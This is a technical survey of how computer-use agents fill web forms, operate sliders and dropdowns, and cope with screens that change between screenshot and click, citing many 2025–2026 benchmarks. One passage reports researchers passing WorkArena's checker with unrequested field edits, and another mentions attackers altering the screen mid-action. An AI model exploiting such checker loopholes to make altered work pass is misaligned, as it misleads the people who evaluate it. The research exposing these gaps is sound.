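A closed dropdown shows its current value but not the alternatives. Nested dropdowns hide even more, because a list of cities, for example, may appear only after the agent chooses a province. In *CI4A* (2026), ordinary agents needed 4.2 steps on average for such menus and got 74% right. An agent that received all the options at the start and set the value with a command needed 1.1 steps and got 100% right. This method works only if the page's controls support such commands.

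Autocomplete fields can look filled when they aren't. If a cost-centre field accepts only listed values, typing "Sales" may leave it unset until the agent picks "Sales Europe" from the suggestions. A screenshot shows text in the field either way.

Agents can enter a date in the wrong field. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of Mac tasks, GPT-5.4 typed a date into a reminder's title instead of setting the due date. The right date was on the screen, but the reminder had no due date.

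Agents can also fail to select times on a calendar grid even when they know which times to choose. In a scheduling task from *ClawBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 tried about a dozen scripts on the weekly grid of the scheduling site Doodle, but selected no times and gave up after 47 turns. In a successful run of the same task, the agent clicked each date and typed the time. The page then showed "4 of 10 times selected", which confirmed that the form had registered the entries.

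### Sliders and the two boxes of FineState-Bench

To set a slider, an agent has to convert a value into a drag distance. One task in *ComponentBench* was to drag a server's load meter to 42%. The bar was about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel stood for about one percentage point. GPT-5.4 mini found the right bar immediately, but its drags kept missing the value, and it ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%.

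*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures finding a control separately from setting it. It has 2,209 cases from desktop, web and phone screens, each with an exact target state, such as a volume of 77.7%. Annotators drew one box around the visible control and another around the part that changes its state. For a slider, the outer box covers the whole control and the inner box marks the place that gives the required value.

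The agent sees a single screenshot and returns two points, one to locate the control and one to operate it. For a drag, the operating point is where the agent would release the mouse. The benchmark then calculates four success rates:

- Control found: the locating point falls inside the control's current outer box.
- Active part hit: the operating point falls inside the current inner box.
- Exact state, outer box: the locating point falls inside the outer box as it would be after the change, and the control's recorded state matches the goal.
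- Exact state, inner box: the operating point falls inside the inner box as it would be after the change, and the recorded state matches the goal.

Some controls move or change size during the operation, so the layout after the change needs separate boxes. The table shows averages across the three platforms for five of the eight models.

| Model | Control found | Active part hit | Exact state, outer box | Exact state, inner box |
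|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 22.8% | 36.6% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 5.6% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

UGround-7B, a small open model trained to locate controls, had the highest average for exact state, at 22.8%. Models found the right control much more often than they hit its active part. On sliders, UGround-7B found the control 82.1% of the time but never hit the position that would set the required value.

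For six of the eight models, the rate of hitting the active part was the same as the exact-state rate for the inner box. Ji and colleagues take this to mean that a correctly placed click usually achieves the goal. But nothing moves in a still screenshot, so the match may only mean that the state check added little to the position check.

Some models also received a hint, which was a box that another model call predicted around the place to operate. The hint raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's exact-state score by 14.9 points on average, from 10.0% to about 25%. The gain was nearly as large when Gemini 2.5 Flash produced its own hint, so the model could often find the place if it first had to describe the target and draw a box around it. A written description of the target without the box made almost no difference.

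In the paper's breakdown by control type, every model scores 0% on date pickers, time pickers, dropdowns and several other controls, even at locating them. Such uniform zeros look more like a fault in the data or scoring than a real result.

### Newer models on live controls

The models in FineState-Bench all date from 2024 or 2025 and had only one attempt. *ComponentBench* gives newer models up to 20 steps on a working web page. Its main set has 2,910 short tasks covering 97 types of control, and people average 2.7 actions and 4.8 seconds per task.

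GPT-5.4 completed 83.8% of the tasks from screenshots alone, and Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4%. With a browser tool that also supplied page structure and allowed several actions per step, GPT-5.4 completed 90.4% and Gemini 3 Flash 95.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 was tested only on a harder set of 912 tasks and completed 65.4% of them from screenshots.

Averages over six models and all input types show which controls caused the most trouble:

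| Control | Tasks completed by agents | Average actions a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slider with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Picker for a range of dates and times | 48.9% | 10.5 |
| Browser's built-in dropdown | 53.1% | 1.4 |

The dropdown's low score is surprising, since people need so few actions to set one. A likely reason is that the open menu may be missing from the agent's screenshot. Tick boxes, switches and similar choices were easier. Agents completed 79.0% of tasks across that group from screenshots and 97.2% with the browser tool.

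An automated analysis sorted 8,864 failed attempts made by five models. In 20.2%, the agent found a slider or meter but couldn't set its value. In another 19.9%, it lost something temporary, such as an open menu or selected text, before confirming it. In 11.6%, it left out a final step such as clicking Apply or Save.

That final step is easy to miss in a task where the page has three similar tables and the agent has to filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros. After the agent chooses "Late" and "EUR", the filters look set, but they take effect only when it presses that table's own Apply button.

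In the more recent *WebPageBench* (2026), the top entry completed all four date-picker tasks but only two of four payment forms. The benchmark has only a few forms, so these results give a rough idea of performance. The strongest models of late 2026 probably handle most ordinary controls well, judging by Artificial Analysis' office tests. Those tests used office programs, though, so they are weaker evidence about the date pickers and dependent fields in an expense portal.

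### Text left over from an earlier entry

Typing doesn't always replace what a field already contains. Suppose a form's Amount field still holds 1200 from an old draft. If the agent clicks after the last digit and types 48200, the field will contain 120048200.

Shao and colleagues found a related fault in gemini-browser, an open-source web agent. Its typing tool reused the search bar from the previous query without checking that the bar was ready for a new one. They class this as a missing check before an action, so the harness is at fault even if the model writes the right search terms. A safer tool would clear the field, enter the new text and read the value back before pressing Enter.

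### Most fields right, most forms wrong

In early tests of form filling, models failed mainly because they clicked in the wrong place. *FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 25 types of web form, and none scored above 5%. The models often chose the right entry but couldn't click the right field. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, chose the right date 99.7% of the time but never clicked a date field correctly. Each model also had to give all its actions for a page at once, so it couldn't correct missed clicks.

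*FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems with forms stored as images, such as scanned PDFs. Most general models scored 3% or less. Claude Computer Use, working in an image editor, scored 21.1%. Claude 4's score rose from 4.5% to 23.0% when a separate model located each field by name.

Misplaced entries caused more errors on crowded forms. The car-loan applications in FormGym averaged 88.6 fields per page, so text that missed its field often landed in another. That produced two errors, because the intended field stayed empty and the other received extra text.

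Even when no clicking is involved, a program can fill in most fields correctly and still get most forms wrong. *CLAIRE* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2026) tested several programs on artificial healthcare forms in which one answer could reveal another required field. A program that matched data to visible labels got 78.4% of fields right but completed only 15.0% of forms. It filled in about half of the fields that earlier answers revealed. In the expense form, such a program could tick "Charge to client" and miss the new field for the client's name.

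Agents can also fill in fields that should stay blank. *CRAFT* (2026), which tests form filling in spreadsheets, reports that an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK filled 96% of the fields that needed a value, but about 42% of the fields it filled should have been left empty. It got 45.6% of fields right and only 9.5% of whole forms. These spreadsheet and healthcare tests didn't require the programs to read a screen, so better screen reading alone wouldn't have fixed the errors.

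### WebChallenger's procedure

A harness can make the agent check the form before submitting it. Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026), in *WebChallenger*, describe a web agent that treats form filling as one routine:

1. The model chooses which fields to fill and supplies a value for each, and the harness enters the values.
2. The harness reads the form again from the DOM.
3. The model gets another chance to fill any required field that is still empty and any field that the page has marked as invalid.
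4. The harness reads the form once more. The model reviews it and can edit a field, submit the form or leave without submitting. The review can run for up to 15 rounds.

The harness recognises invalid fields by aria-invalid, an attribute that web developers use to tell screen readers that a value has failed a check. In the expense form, the routine would catch a blank date if the page marked the field as required. It would also catch "5 October" in a field that accepts only digits, if the page set aria-invalid.

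It wouldn't necessarily catch an error that the page shows only in red text, or one that the company's server detects only after submission. The third step would also miss $43,200 and 10 May, because both are valid values. The model might catch the wrong date during its review. But if it misread the chart at the start, it would probably compare the amount with the same misread number and find that they match.

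Hwang and colleagues removed this routine along with similar ones for searching and choosing from dropdowns. Success on 165 web tasks fell from 58.8% to 49.1%. On the 35 tasks in a shop's content management system, which has many forms and filter menus, it fell from 60.0% to 40.0%, a difference of seven tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the form routine.

Keerthana and Gupta measured the effect of validation more directly. When the source data was clean, their system completed every form with or without its validator. When half of the records contained errors such as reversed dates, removing the validator cut success to 50%. However, the validator had detailed rules for each form and records that already contained the corrected values, and an agent using an unfamiliar portal has neither.

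Asking the model again to fill an empty field may encourage it to invent a value, for example if the form requires a reason for the trip and the employee never gave one. *Fara-1.5* (2026) shows a better approach. A feedback form required a comment on how a colleague could improve, which the user hadn't supplied. The agent asked the user for the comment, entered it word for word and submitted the form.

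### Accepted but wrong

Most forms check only whether a value is allowed, so the expense portal will accept 10 May as readily as 5 October and won't flag a mistaken tick in "Charge to client". The agent then gets a confirmation page for a claim the employee did not intend.

Even a benchmark's checker can miss this kind of error. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examined the checker in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks. The checker compares the saved values of the requested fields with the right answers, and relies on a script in the page to flag changes to any other field. The researchers filled in an extra field that the task hadn't mentioned, then submitted the form. When the checker ran only once, after submission, it passed the altered form in all 36 valid tests.

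A harness could guard against this by recording every field's value when the form opens and checking for changes just before submission. That would reveal a tick the agent had added to "Charge to client", but not that the currency had been set to euros from the start, so the employee would also need to see the full list of values before the agent pressed Submit.

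## Why is a visible control not always ready?

An agent can fill in a form correctly, click the centre of the Submit button and still fail to submit it, because a visible button may not be able to respond to a click. The screenshot shows the button at one moment, but whether the click works depends on what the program is doing when the click arrives, often several seconds later.

### Loading, disabled, covered, unfocused or about to move

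On the expense form, a control can be visible but not ready in at least five ways:

- Still loading. The browser has drawn the Submit button, but the script that responds to clicks hasn't finished loading.
- Disabled. The page keeps the button switched off while it checks the amount, and may show this only by a paler shade.
- Covered. Another window, or a transparent layer of the page, lies over the button and takes the click.
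- Without keyboard focus. The Amount field is in plain view, but the cursor is still in the date field, so the digits go there.
- About to move. A banner is loading above the button and will push it down.

The window covering a button can belong to the agent itself. In one case, UI-TARS-desktop's status window covered WhatsApp's send button and received the click meant for it. The agent had been able to type the greeting because the status window didn't cover the text field. Shao and colleagues attribute the failure to the harness, which had the button's position but didn't check which window would receive a click there.

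Other agents in the same collection acted before their target was ready. llama4-computer-use sent a search query before activating the browser, AppAgent typed before selecting the chat field, and Surf issued terminal commands without opening a terminal. Shao and colleagues found such missing readiness checks in 13 of the 40 applications.

The agent cua checked the result of a key press too soon. It treated an early acknowledgement of the key press as success, although the screen hadn't changed yet. A model that relies on the outdated screenshot may press the key again.

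Shao and colleagues found faults like cua's in eight applications, averaging 1.38 cases each, or about 11 of the 335 failures. This is probably an undercount, because they excluded failures that appeared in only a few runs because of an unstable environment, and timing faults tend to be intermittent.

### A gap of about six and a half seconds

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between capturing a screenshot and sending the click or key press for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. This observation-to-action gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu studied changes that an attacker makes during the gap, but a slow-loading banner can just as easily appear in that time.

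The sample had only ten tasks and a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, so the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 9 seconds. Xu measured a mean of 4.06 seconds on a simple checkout page.

Agents spend most of this time waiting for the model to respond. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, a leading open-source agent of that year, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Calls to the large model for planning and for reviewing the last action took 75–94% of the total time, while taking screenshots and carrying out actions took a few per cent. The agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person can do in under 30 seconds.

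Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each request to the model included the history of all previous steps. Current models are faster, but an agent that resends a growing history will still tend to slow down. On an expense claim, the delay would then be longest near the end, when the agent presses Submit.

Looking up a button's state in the accessibility tree can be slow. Abhyankar and colleagues found that building the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on how many elements the program had. A harness that reads the tree before each click may therefore click a button that was listed as enabled, using information that is already out of date.

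### Stale actions and premature observations

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, give exact definitions of the two timing errors. Let s(t) be the screen at time t. At step k, the agent takes a screenshot at time tₖ, so it observes oₖ = s(tₖ). The harness sends the resulting action aₖ later, at time tₖᵃᶜᵗ. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s, and 0 if it isn't. The action is stale if:

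v(aₖ, oₖ) > v(aₖ, s(tₖᵃᶜᵗ))

A stale action is one that was valid on the screenshot but no longer valid on the screen when the harness sent it, so an action that was wrong from the start doesn't count as stale.

The interface then needs time to respond. Let tₖʳᵈʸ be the moment when it has finished, and tₖ₊₁ the time of the next screenshot. The observation is premature if:

tₖ₊₁ < tₖʳᵈʸ

If the screenshot comes later than tₖʳᵈʸ, the agent has idled for the difference.

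Suppose the agent takes a screenshot of the completed claim at 0 seconds and clicks Submit at 6.5 seconds. If a banner moved the button at 3 seconds, the click is aimed at the button's old position. If nothing moved, the portal might still need 2.1 seconds to show its confirmation, which would then appear at 8.6 seconds. A harness that waits two seconds after each click takes the next screenshot at 8.5 seconds, 0.1 seconds too early, and the form still looks unsubmitted. A harness that waits ten seconds captures the confirmation but waits 7.9 seconds longer than necessary.

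Su and colleagues measured how often these errors occur by running Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks with the benchmark's usual fixed waits. They classified 9.6% of steps as starting from a premature screenshot and 17.4% as stale.

The figure for stale steps overstates the danger. A log doesn't show whether an action was still valid, so Su and colleagues counted a step as stale if anything significant changed on the screen before the action, even far from the target. When they counted only changes around the target, the rate was 1.2% of the actions aimed at a particular point. That is low for a short task, but at that rate, the area around the target would have changed before about four of 318 clicks.

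The problem is much worse on pages that change while the agent works. On DynaCU-Bench, a benchmark of such pages, including dashboards, carousels and games, one version of the agent didn't check the target before acting, and the target had changed before 15.9% of such actions.

### Four events and four failures

A single figure for delay doesn't explain why an action failed. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, split each response into four events. E is a relevant change in the environment, O is the moment when an observation becomes available to the agent, D is the moment when the harness commits to an action and can no longer alter it, and A is the moment when the application receives it. The order of these events determines which of four failures occurs:

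| Failure | What goes wrong | Example on the expense form | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | A message about the date format flashes up between two screenshots | Keep watching between screenshots |
| Stale | Newer evidence arrives before D, but the agent uses older evidence | A new screenshot shows that Submit has moved, but the click goes to its old position | Let new evidence change the pending action |
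| Invalidated | The action is right at D and wrong by A | Submit moves just after the harness commits to the click | Deliver the action sooner |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | The portal logs the user out before the click arrives | Respond faster |

Su and colleagues call any action "stale" if a change on the screen made it wrong before the harness sent it, whether or not newer evidence was available. Chen and Wang use the term more narrowly.

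In two example runs, the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Both clicks failed, each arriving 400 milliseconds after the observation. In one run, the notification vanished after the harness had committed to the click, so faster delivery could have made the click succeed. In the other, it vanished before the harness committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent one.

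Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a test environment that can run the same task under three conditions. In Paused, the task waits while the agent thinks. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as it would from a live program, but its response stays valid however long it takes. In Live, the task also changes while the agent thinks, so a slow response can become wrong. A drop in performance from Paused to Replay would suggest that the changing screenshots confuse the agent, while a drop from Replay to Live shows that the agent coped with the screenshots but responded too late.

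The environment has five tasks: clicking a notification before it disappears, clicking a moving balloon, typing a verification code that expires, pressing a Continue button that a banner pushes down, and following a trading signal that can switch from "buy" to "sell". Each agent first had to show that it could do the task in the Paused condition. Each experiment had 100 trials.

One agent, which used separate models for planning and for locating targets, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials but 29% of Live ones. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial. It took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification disappeared after four. With the balloon and the trading signal, it met the deadline, but its success rate still fell from 100% to zero because the balloon had moved or the signal had reversed by the time it acted.

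Ordinary benchmarks can't reveal such failures. Even OSWorld, where the program keeps running while the agent thinks, doesn't score agents on whether their actions arrive late.

### The moving balloon

If the balloon moves at a constant speed, its distance from the position in the screenshot is:

distance = speed × delay

Chen and Wang compared three responses to a change on the screen: keep the original action, restart the model on a newer screenshot, or update only the position or the value in the pending action. The table shows successes out of 100 for Qwen3.8-27B in Live.

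| What changes while the model is responding | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel a second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
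| Banner moves the Continue button after 2 seconds | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

The model took 5.3 seconds to respond on the notification task, which gives a rough estimate of the delay. In that time, the balloon drifts about 11 pixels at 2 pixels a second, and the original click still hits. At 4 pixels a second, it drifts about 21 pixels, and the click misses. The speed at which the click starts to miss must therefore be between 2 and 4 pixels a second.

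Restarting the model added up to 6.1 seconds. At 2 pixels a second, the balloon moves another 12 pixels in that time, so the second click can miss even though it uses a newer screenshot. The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, because the delay comes from a different task and a cutoff between 11 and 12 pixels is suspiciously precise. But a restart begins a new gap between screenshot and click that is at least as long as the first, and the balloon keeps moving.

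The restart method also succeeded when the balloon moved at 1 pixel a second, but perhaps only because the controller never restarted the model. A restart required the balloon to move 6 pixels, and in 5.3 seconds it would have moved about 5.

Updating the click took a median of 1.2 milliseconds, during which a balloon moving at 4 pixels a second moves about 0.005 pixels. The click uses the balloon's latest position instead of its original one, although the model still takes as long to choose the action as it would without the update.

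Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, keeps taking screenshots while the model is thinking. Just before committing to an action, it compares the action with the newest screenshot. It can then keep the action, change its position or value, or start a new decision. It can also wait until the last moment to set the position.

Chronotope is also faster in general, with a median delay 85.5% lower than that of Agent S3, an open-source agent, when both used the same Qwen model. With eight seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. With 16 seconds, Agent S3 succeeded in 88% of trials. Most of the reduction in delay came from having the model write less, since Agent S3 spent more than half its time writing text to check the last action, analyse the screenshot and plan the next step. Running the controller on the graphics processor reduced the total delay by only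 another 2.4%.

The perfect scores come from updates designed for each task, such as finding the balloon again or rereading the code. An office agent would need a general way to recognise the same Submit button after the page has changed. The method was also less reliable with a different model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which went from 0 to 69 hits out of 100 on a balloon moving at 8 pixels a second.

### How long should the harness wait?

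Agents usually wait a fixed time after each action to avoid observing the screen too early. This wait ranges from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts.

No single wait suits every action. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs with MiMo, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle, but the slowest 1% of steps took at least 15.8 seconds.

Meituan, a Chinese services company, uses agents to test its phone apps and has them wait 20 seconds after each action. *WAITLENS* (Ikeura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 468 clicks on cheap phones with slow connections. The app was ready within 20 seconds after 98.9% of the clicks, but the median time until it was ready was only 6.97 seconds. The agents spent 42.3% of the measured time waiting, and nearly two thirds of that waiting came after the app was ready.

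WaitLens replaces the fixed wait with a small vision-language model that decides when the screen is ready. It receives the screenshot from before the action, up to four recent ones and the current one. The harness takes screenshots at quarter-second intervals and moves on after two "ready" answers in a row, or after 20 seconds at the latest. Ikeura and colleagues compared it with fixed waits on recordings of 3,868 actions:

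| Wait | Premature screenshots | Average wait | Average wait after the app was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.13% | 20.0 s | 18.0 s |
| 10 seconds | 2.25% | 10.0 s | 8.0 s |
| 5 seconds | 8.04% | 5.0 s | 3.3 s |
| 3 seconds | 13.16% | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 seconds | 23.60% | 2.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 1 second | 71.79% | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |
| WaitLens | 15.64% | 2.2 s | 0.9 s |

WaitLens is much faster than Meituan's 20 seconds, but it takes a premature screenshot after almost one action in six. A plain three-second wait produces slightly fewer premature screenshots and takes only 0.8 seconds longer per step. Over 318 steps, WaitLens would save about four minutes compared with the three-second wait, but would take about eight more premature screenshots.

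Ikeura and colleagues reply that choosing a three-second wait requires knowing in advance how fast the apps will be. Their data supports this, since at least half of the clicks on the slow phones needed 6.97 seconds or longer. A three-second wait would have been too short for most clicks on those phones. An adaptive wait makes most sense when speeds vary a lot or are unknown.

The recordings play out the same way whatever the agent does next, so they can't show how much harm a premature screenshot does. The agent may recognise that the page is still loading, wait and look again, or it may mistake the page for the finished one and click the wrong thing.

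### A still screen may not be a finished one

A harness that waits for the pixels to stop changing, instead of guessing when a page is ready, can still act too early or wait too long. A page can pause halfway through loading while it waits for a server, and a finished page can keep moving because of a clock, a blinking cursor or an advertisement.

WaitLens made errors on unfinished pages that looked complete. In some cases, the page's outline had appeared but its main content hadn't. For instance, a shop's name was visible but the list of offers beneath it wasn't, and the gap looked like deliberate white space. In others, the page seemed complete and then changed, as when a voucher's price was replaced a moment later. An expense form could cause the same problem if it shows a total immediately and then corrects it after looking up the exchange rate.

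Larger general-purpose models aren't necessarily better at judging whether a screen is ready. Qwen3.8-Max called 75% of unready screens ready, compared with 25% for WaitLens, a much smaller model trained for the task. Ikeura and colleagues suggest also telling WaitLens which action the agent has just taken and why. For example, if the agent has just opened a list of offers, that is a reason to wait for the list to appear.

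Su and colleagues trained their own small model to detect when a screen has settled. They recorded agents at work and labelled a moment as settled only if nothing significant changed during the next second, so the model learned what screens look like just before they change again. It wrongly classified the screen as settled in 1 of 201 moments when the screen was about to change after an action, and correctly did so for 183 of 196 screens that had finished changing.

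Because the horizon is only one second, a page that pauses for three seconds and then changes would still get the label "settled". An agent that waited for still pixels was also slower on OSWorld, spending 179.8 seconds per task outside the model's reasoning, compared with 113.1 seconds for one that used the trained model.

### Checking the screen before the click

Better waiting does not prevent stale actions, in which the screen changes after the model's screenshot but before the click. Xu's remedy, PUSV, takes a fresh screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It checks a small patch around the target, then the rest of the screen, then the list of open windows. If something differs too much, the harness cancels the click and the model decides again.

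This check would catch a banner that had moved the Submit button, but it can also cancel a good click because a number changed elsewhere on the page. It runs only once, after the model has finished reasoning, so if the page changes early, all the model's reasoning after that is wasted.

Su and colleagues' system, NightWatch, watches the screen throughout. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters receives up to ten frames a second and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the target is still there and whether anything is still loading. It never chooses an action. Simple rules turn its answers into three interventions:

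- Interrupt: if a new dialog, error or page appears while the main model is thinking, the harness cancels the reasoning and starts again from the current screen.
- Void: if the target has gone, changed or been covered just before a click, the harness discards the click.
- Wake: once the screen has settled after an action, the harness takes the next screenshot, with a maximum wait of ten seconds.

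In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square, and the agent's next click was correct.

The table compares the methods with MiMo-V2.6-Flash as the main model. Results are averaged over three runs. AOI, an earlier method, saves frames between steps and adds them to the next observation.

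| Method | OSWorld tasks completed | Premature steps | Stale steps | Time per OSWorld task | DynaCU-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed waits | 66.3% | 9.6% | 17.4% | 666 s | 39.5% |
| AOI | 63.0% | 3.5% | 8.9% | 789 s | 37.4% |
| PUSV | 67.3% | 7.1% | 12.2% | 701 s | 33.3% |
| NightWatch | 68.0% | 2.6% | 8.3% | 615 s | 44.2% |

On OSWorld, NightWatch cut the time spent outside the model's reasoning by 33%, from 197.4 to 132.7 seconds per task. Reasoning takes up so much of the total that the whole task became only 8% faster. Most of the saving comes from waking the agent promptly, since NightWatch interrupted the model only about once every two tasks and discarded a click about once every 33 tasks.

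The evidence that it helps agents complete more tasks is much weaker. The difference on OSWorld is well within the variation between runs. On the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, the 4.7-point gain is seven more successes in 147 attempts, and Qwen3.8-27B gained nothing. That gain could be luck, because when Su and colleagues rebuilt the fixed two-second wait in their own harness, it scored 33.3% instead of 39.5%, a larger difference between two versions of the same method.

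PUSV's drop on DynaCU-Bench is no larger than that, but harmless screen changes could plausibly explain it. PUSV did worst on live dashboards and short-lived notifications, where such changes affect much of the screen.

### Messages that vanish between screenshots

Sometimes an important change on the screen comes and goes before the agent takes its next screenshot. In one task from DynamicGUIBench, a page briefly displays the message "Cache Error, then click Refresh". An agent that misses it keeps pressing the Login button.

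*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 149 desktop tasks in which something decisive can happen between two screenshots. The best existing agent, using the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of them, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, completed 8.7%. Both models are weak by late-2026 standards, and Qwen3-VL-8B completes only about a quarter of ordinary OSWorld tasks, so missing what happened between screenshots explains only some of the failures.

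Giving the agent selected frames from a recording of the screen raised its score to 17.4%, a gain of about three tasks. The full system reached 22.1%, but it also had GPT-5.4-mini review the agent's progress. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed it instead, the score was 11.3%, lower than with no additions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on the stronger reviewer, although the recording may have given it something useful to review.

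More frames don't always help. Adding three evenly spaced frames gave 16.4%, compared with 16.8% for one. An agent needs the frame that shows the error message, and evenly spaced frames can easily miss it.

### When the agent has to decide again

Updating a planned action works only while that action is still the right one. If a banner moves the Submit button, the agent should still press Submit, so the harness can correct the click's position. If a verification code expires, the agent should still type into the same field, but with a new code. If a trading signal switches from "buy" to "sell", correcting the position of the "buy" click doesn't help, and the model has to decide again.

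The same problem could occur on the expense form even if nothing moves. While the model prepares its click, the message "A claim for this amount already exists" may appear, with the Submit button still enabled and in the same place. A controller that updates only the button's position would hit it accurately and file the claim twice.

NightWatch might catch this, because one of its questions is whether a new error or warning has appeared. It is less likely to catch a change to ordinary content. If the total on the dashboard changed from $48,200 to $48,900 while the model was deciding what to copy, no dialog, error or new page would appear to interrupt the model. The questions are the same for every task, so none of them covers whether this particular number still matters.

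The screen can also change while the agent is making a new decision. On DynaCU-Bench, the MiMo agent failed the same 21 of 49 tasks in every run, with or without NightWatch. The model spent 9.1 seconds per step on these tasks, and the notifications and game pieces often changed faster than that. Restarting from the latest screen can't help if that screen is out of date before the model answers, so such tasks need a faster agent.

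When a balloon jumped 96 pixels and then stopped, restarting the model worked in 99 of 100 trials. An expense form usually behaves the same way, changing once and then staying as it is. If a warning appears just before the agent presses Submit, a few more seconds of thought are worth it to avoid filing the claim twice.

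## Can an agent tell whether its action worked?

After each action, the agent has to judge from the next screenshot whether the action worked. Suppose it tries to tick the box that confirms the receipts. In the new screenshot, a box is ticked, but a banner has also disappeared and the total has moved. The agent has to notice the tick, which may be only a few pixels wide, and decide whether its click put it there, since the page may have just loaded a saved draft. It also has to check that this is the right box, because the label might read "Receipts missing".

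Sometimes an agent can't tell from the screen whether its action worked. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, point out that a screenshot shows only part of a computer's state. It omits the clipboard and the files on disk, for example, so two different states can look almost the same. A saved document and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar, while a blinking cursor changes the screenshot even though nothing relevant has happened.

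### Spotting the difference

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice changes, using 4,400 pairs of web page screenshots. In 3,900 pairs, one element differed in one visual property, such as colour, text or corner roundness. The other 500 pairs were identical. Thirteen models had to list any differences, with no hint about where to look. The table covers six of the models.

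| Model | Large changes found | Small changes found | All changes found | Identical pairs called different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.5% | 22.7% | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.2% | 18.6% | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 18.2% | 34.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 21.8% | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.5% | 9.3% | 17.1% | 24.2% |

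Even the best model missed about three in five changes. The identical pairs show whether a model reports differences that don't exist, as GLM-4.6V-Flash did in almost a quarter of them.

Some kinds of change were much easier to find than others, and the number of altered pixels didn't explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of changes that shifted whole rows of text, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of changes to the wording. No model found more than 26.7% of changes to a colour gradient, although these altered more pixels than changes to the wording did. An agent filling in an expense form should therefore notice a written error message fairly easily. It may miss a button turning paler when the page disables it, since the best model found only 58.3% of changes in opacity.

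An agent's task is easier in one respect, because it can first check the place it just clicked. The models tested are also older than the best models of late 2026. The low scores are probably more relevant to unexpected changes, such as a currency field that resets when the agent edits the amount.

### Working out what happened

Pillai and colleagues tested whether models can work out which events caused a change. They recorded people doing office work in about 15 Linux applications, built two tests from the recordings, and gave them to eight models in July 2026.

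The first test has 463 cases, each with three shuffled screenshots that the model has to put in order. The screenshots may be seconds or minutes apart. In 105 cases, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to pick it out without knowing that it is there. A random answer would be right one time in 12.

Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, getting exactly right answers in 65.1% of the ordinary cases and 65.7% of the cases with a stray screenshot. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the stray screenshot in 97.1% of cases but got the full answer right in only 51.4%. When it had removed the stray screenshot, it had two left to order, and it ordered them correctly about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

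GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 often seemed to skip comparing the screenshots. Of their wrong answers, 38–46% repeated the order in which they had received the screenshots, while at most 5.5% reversed it. This pattern was weaker in the other models. An agent normally receives its screenshots in the right order, so copying that order does no direct harm, but it can hide a model's failure to work out what happened.

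The second test has 1,550 pairs of images, taken just before and just after a single action. The model has to identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command, and give details such as the position or the keys. Human reviewers removed pairs that didn't clearly show which action had happened.

The study scores each type of action with F1, which combines two measures. For drags, precision is the share of the model's "drag" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real drags that the model labels as drags:

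F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test has about 172 drags. If a model answers "drag" 150 times and is right 120 times, its precision is 0.80, its recall is about 0.70 and its F1 is about 0.75.

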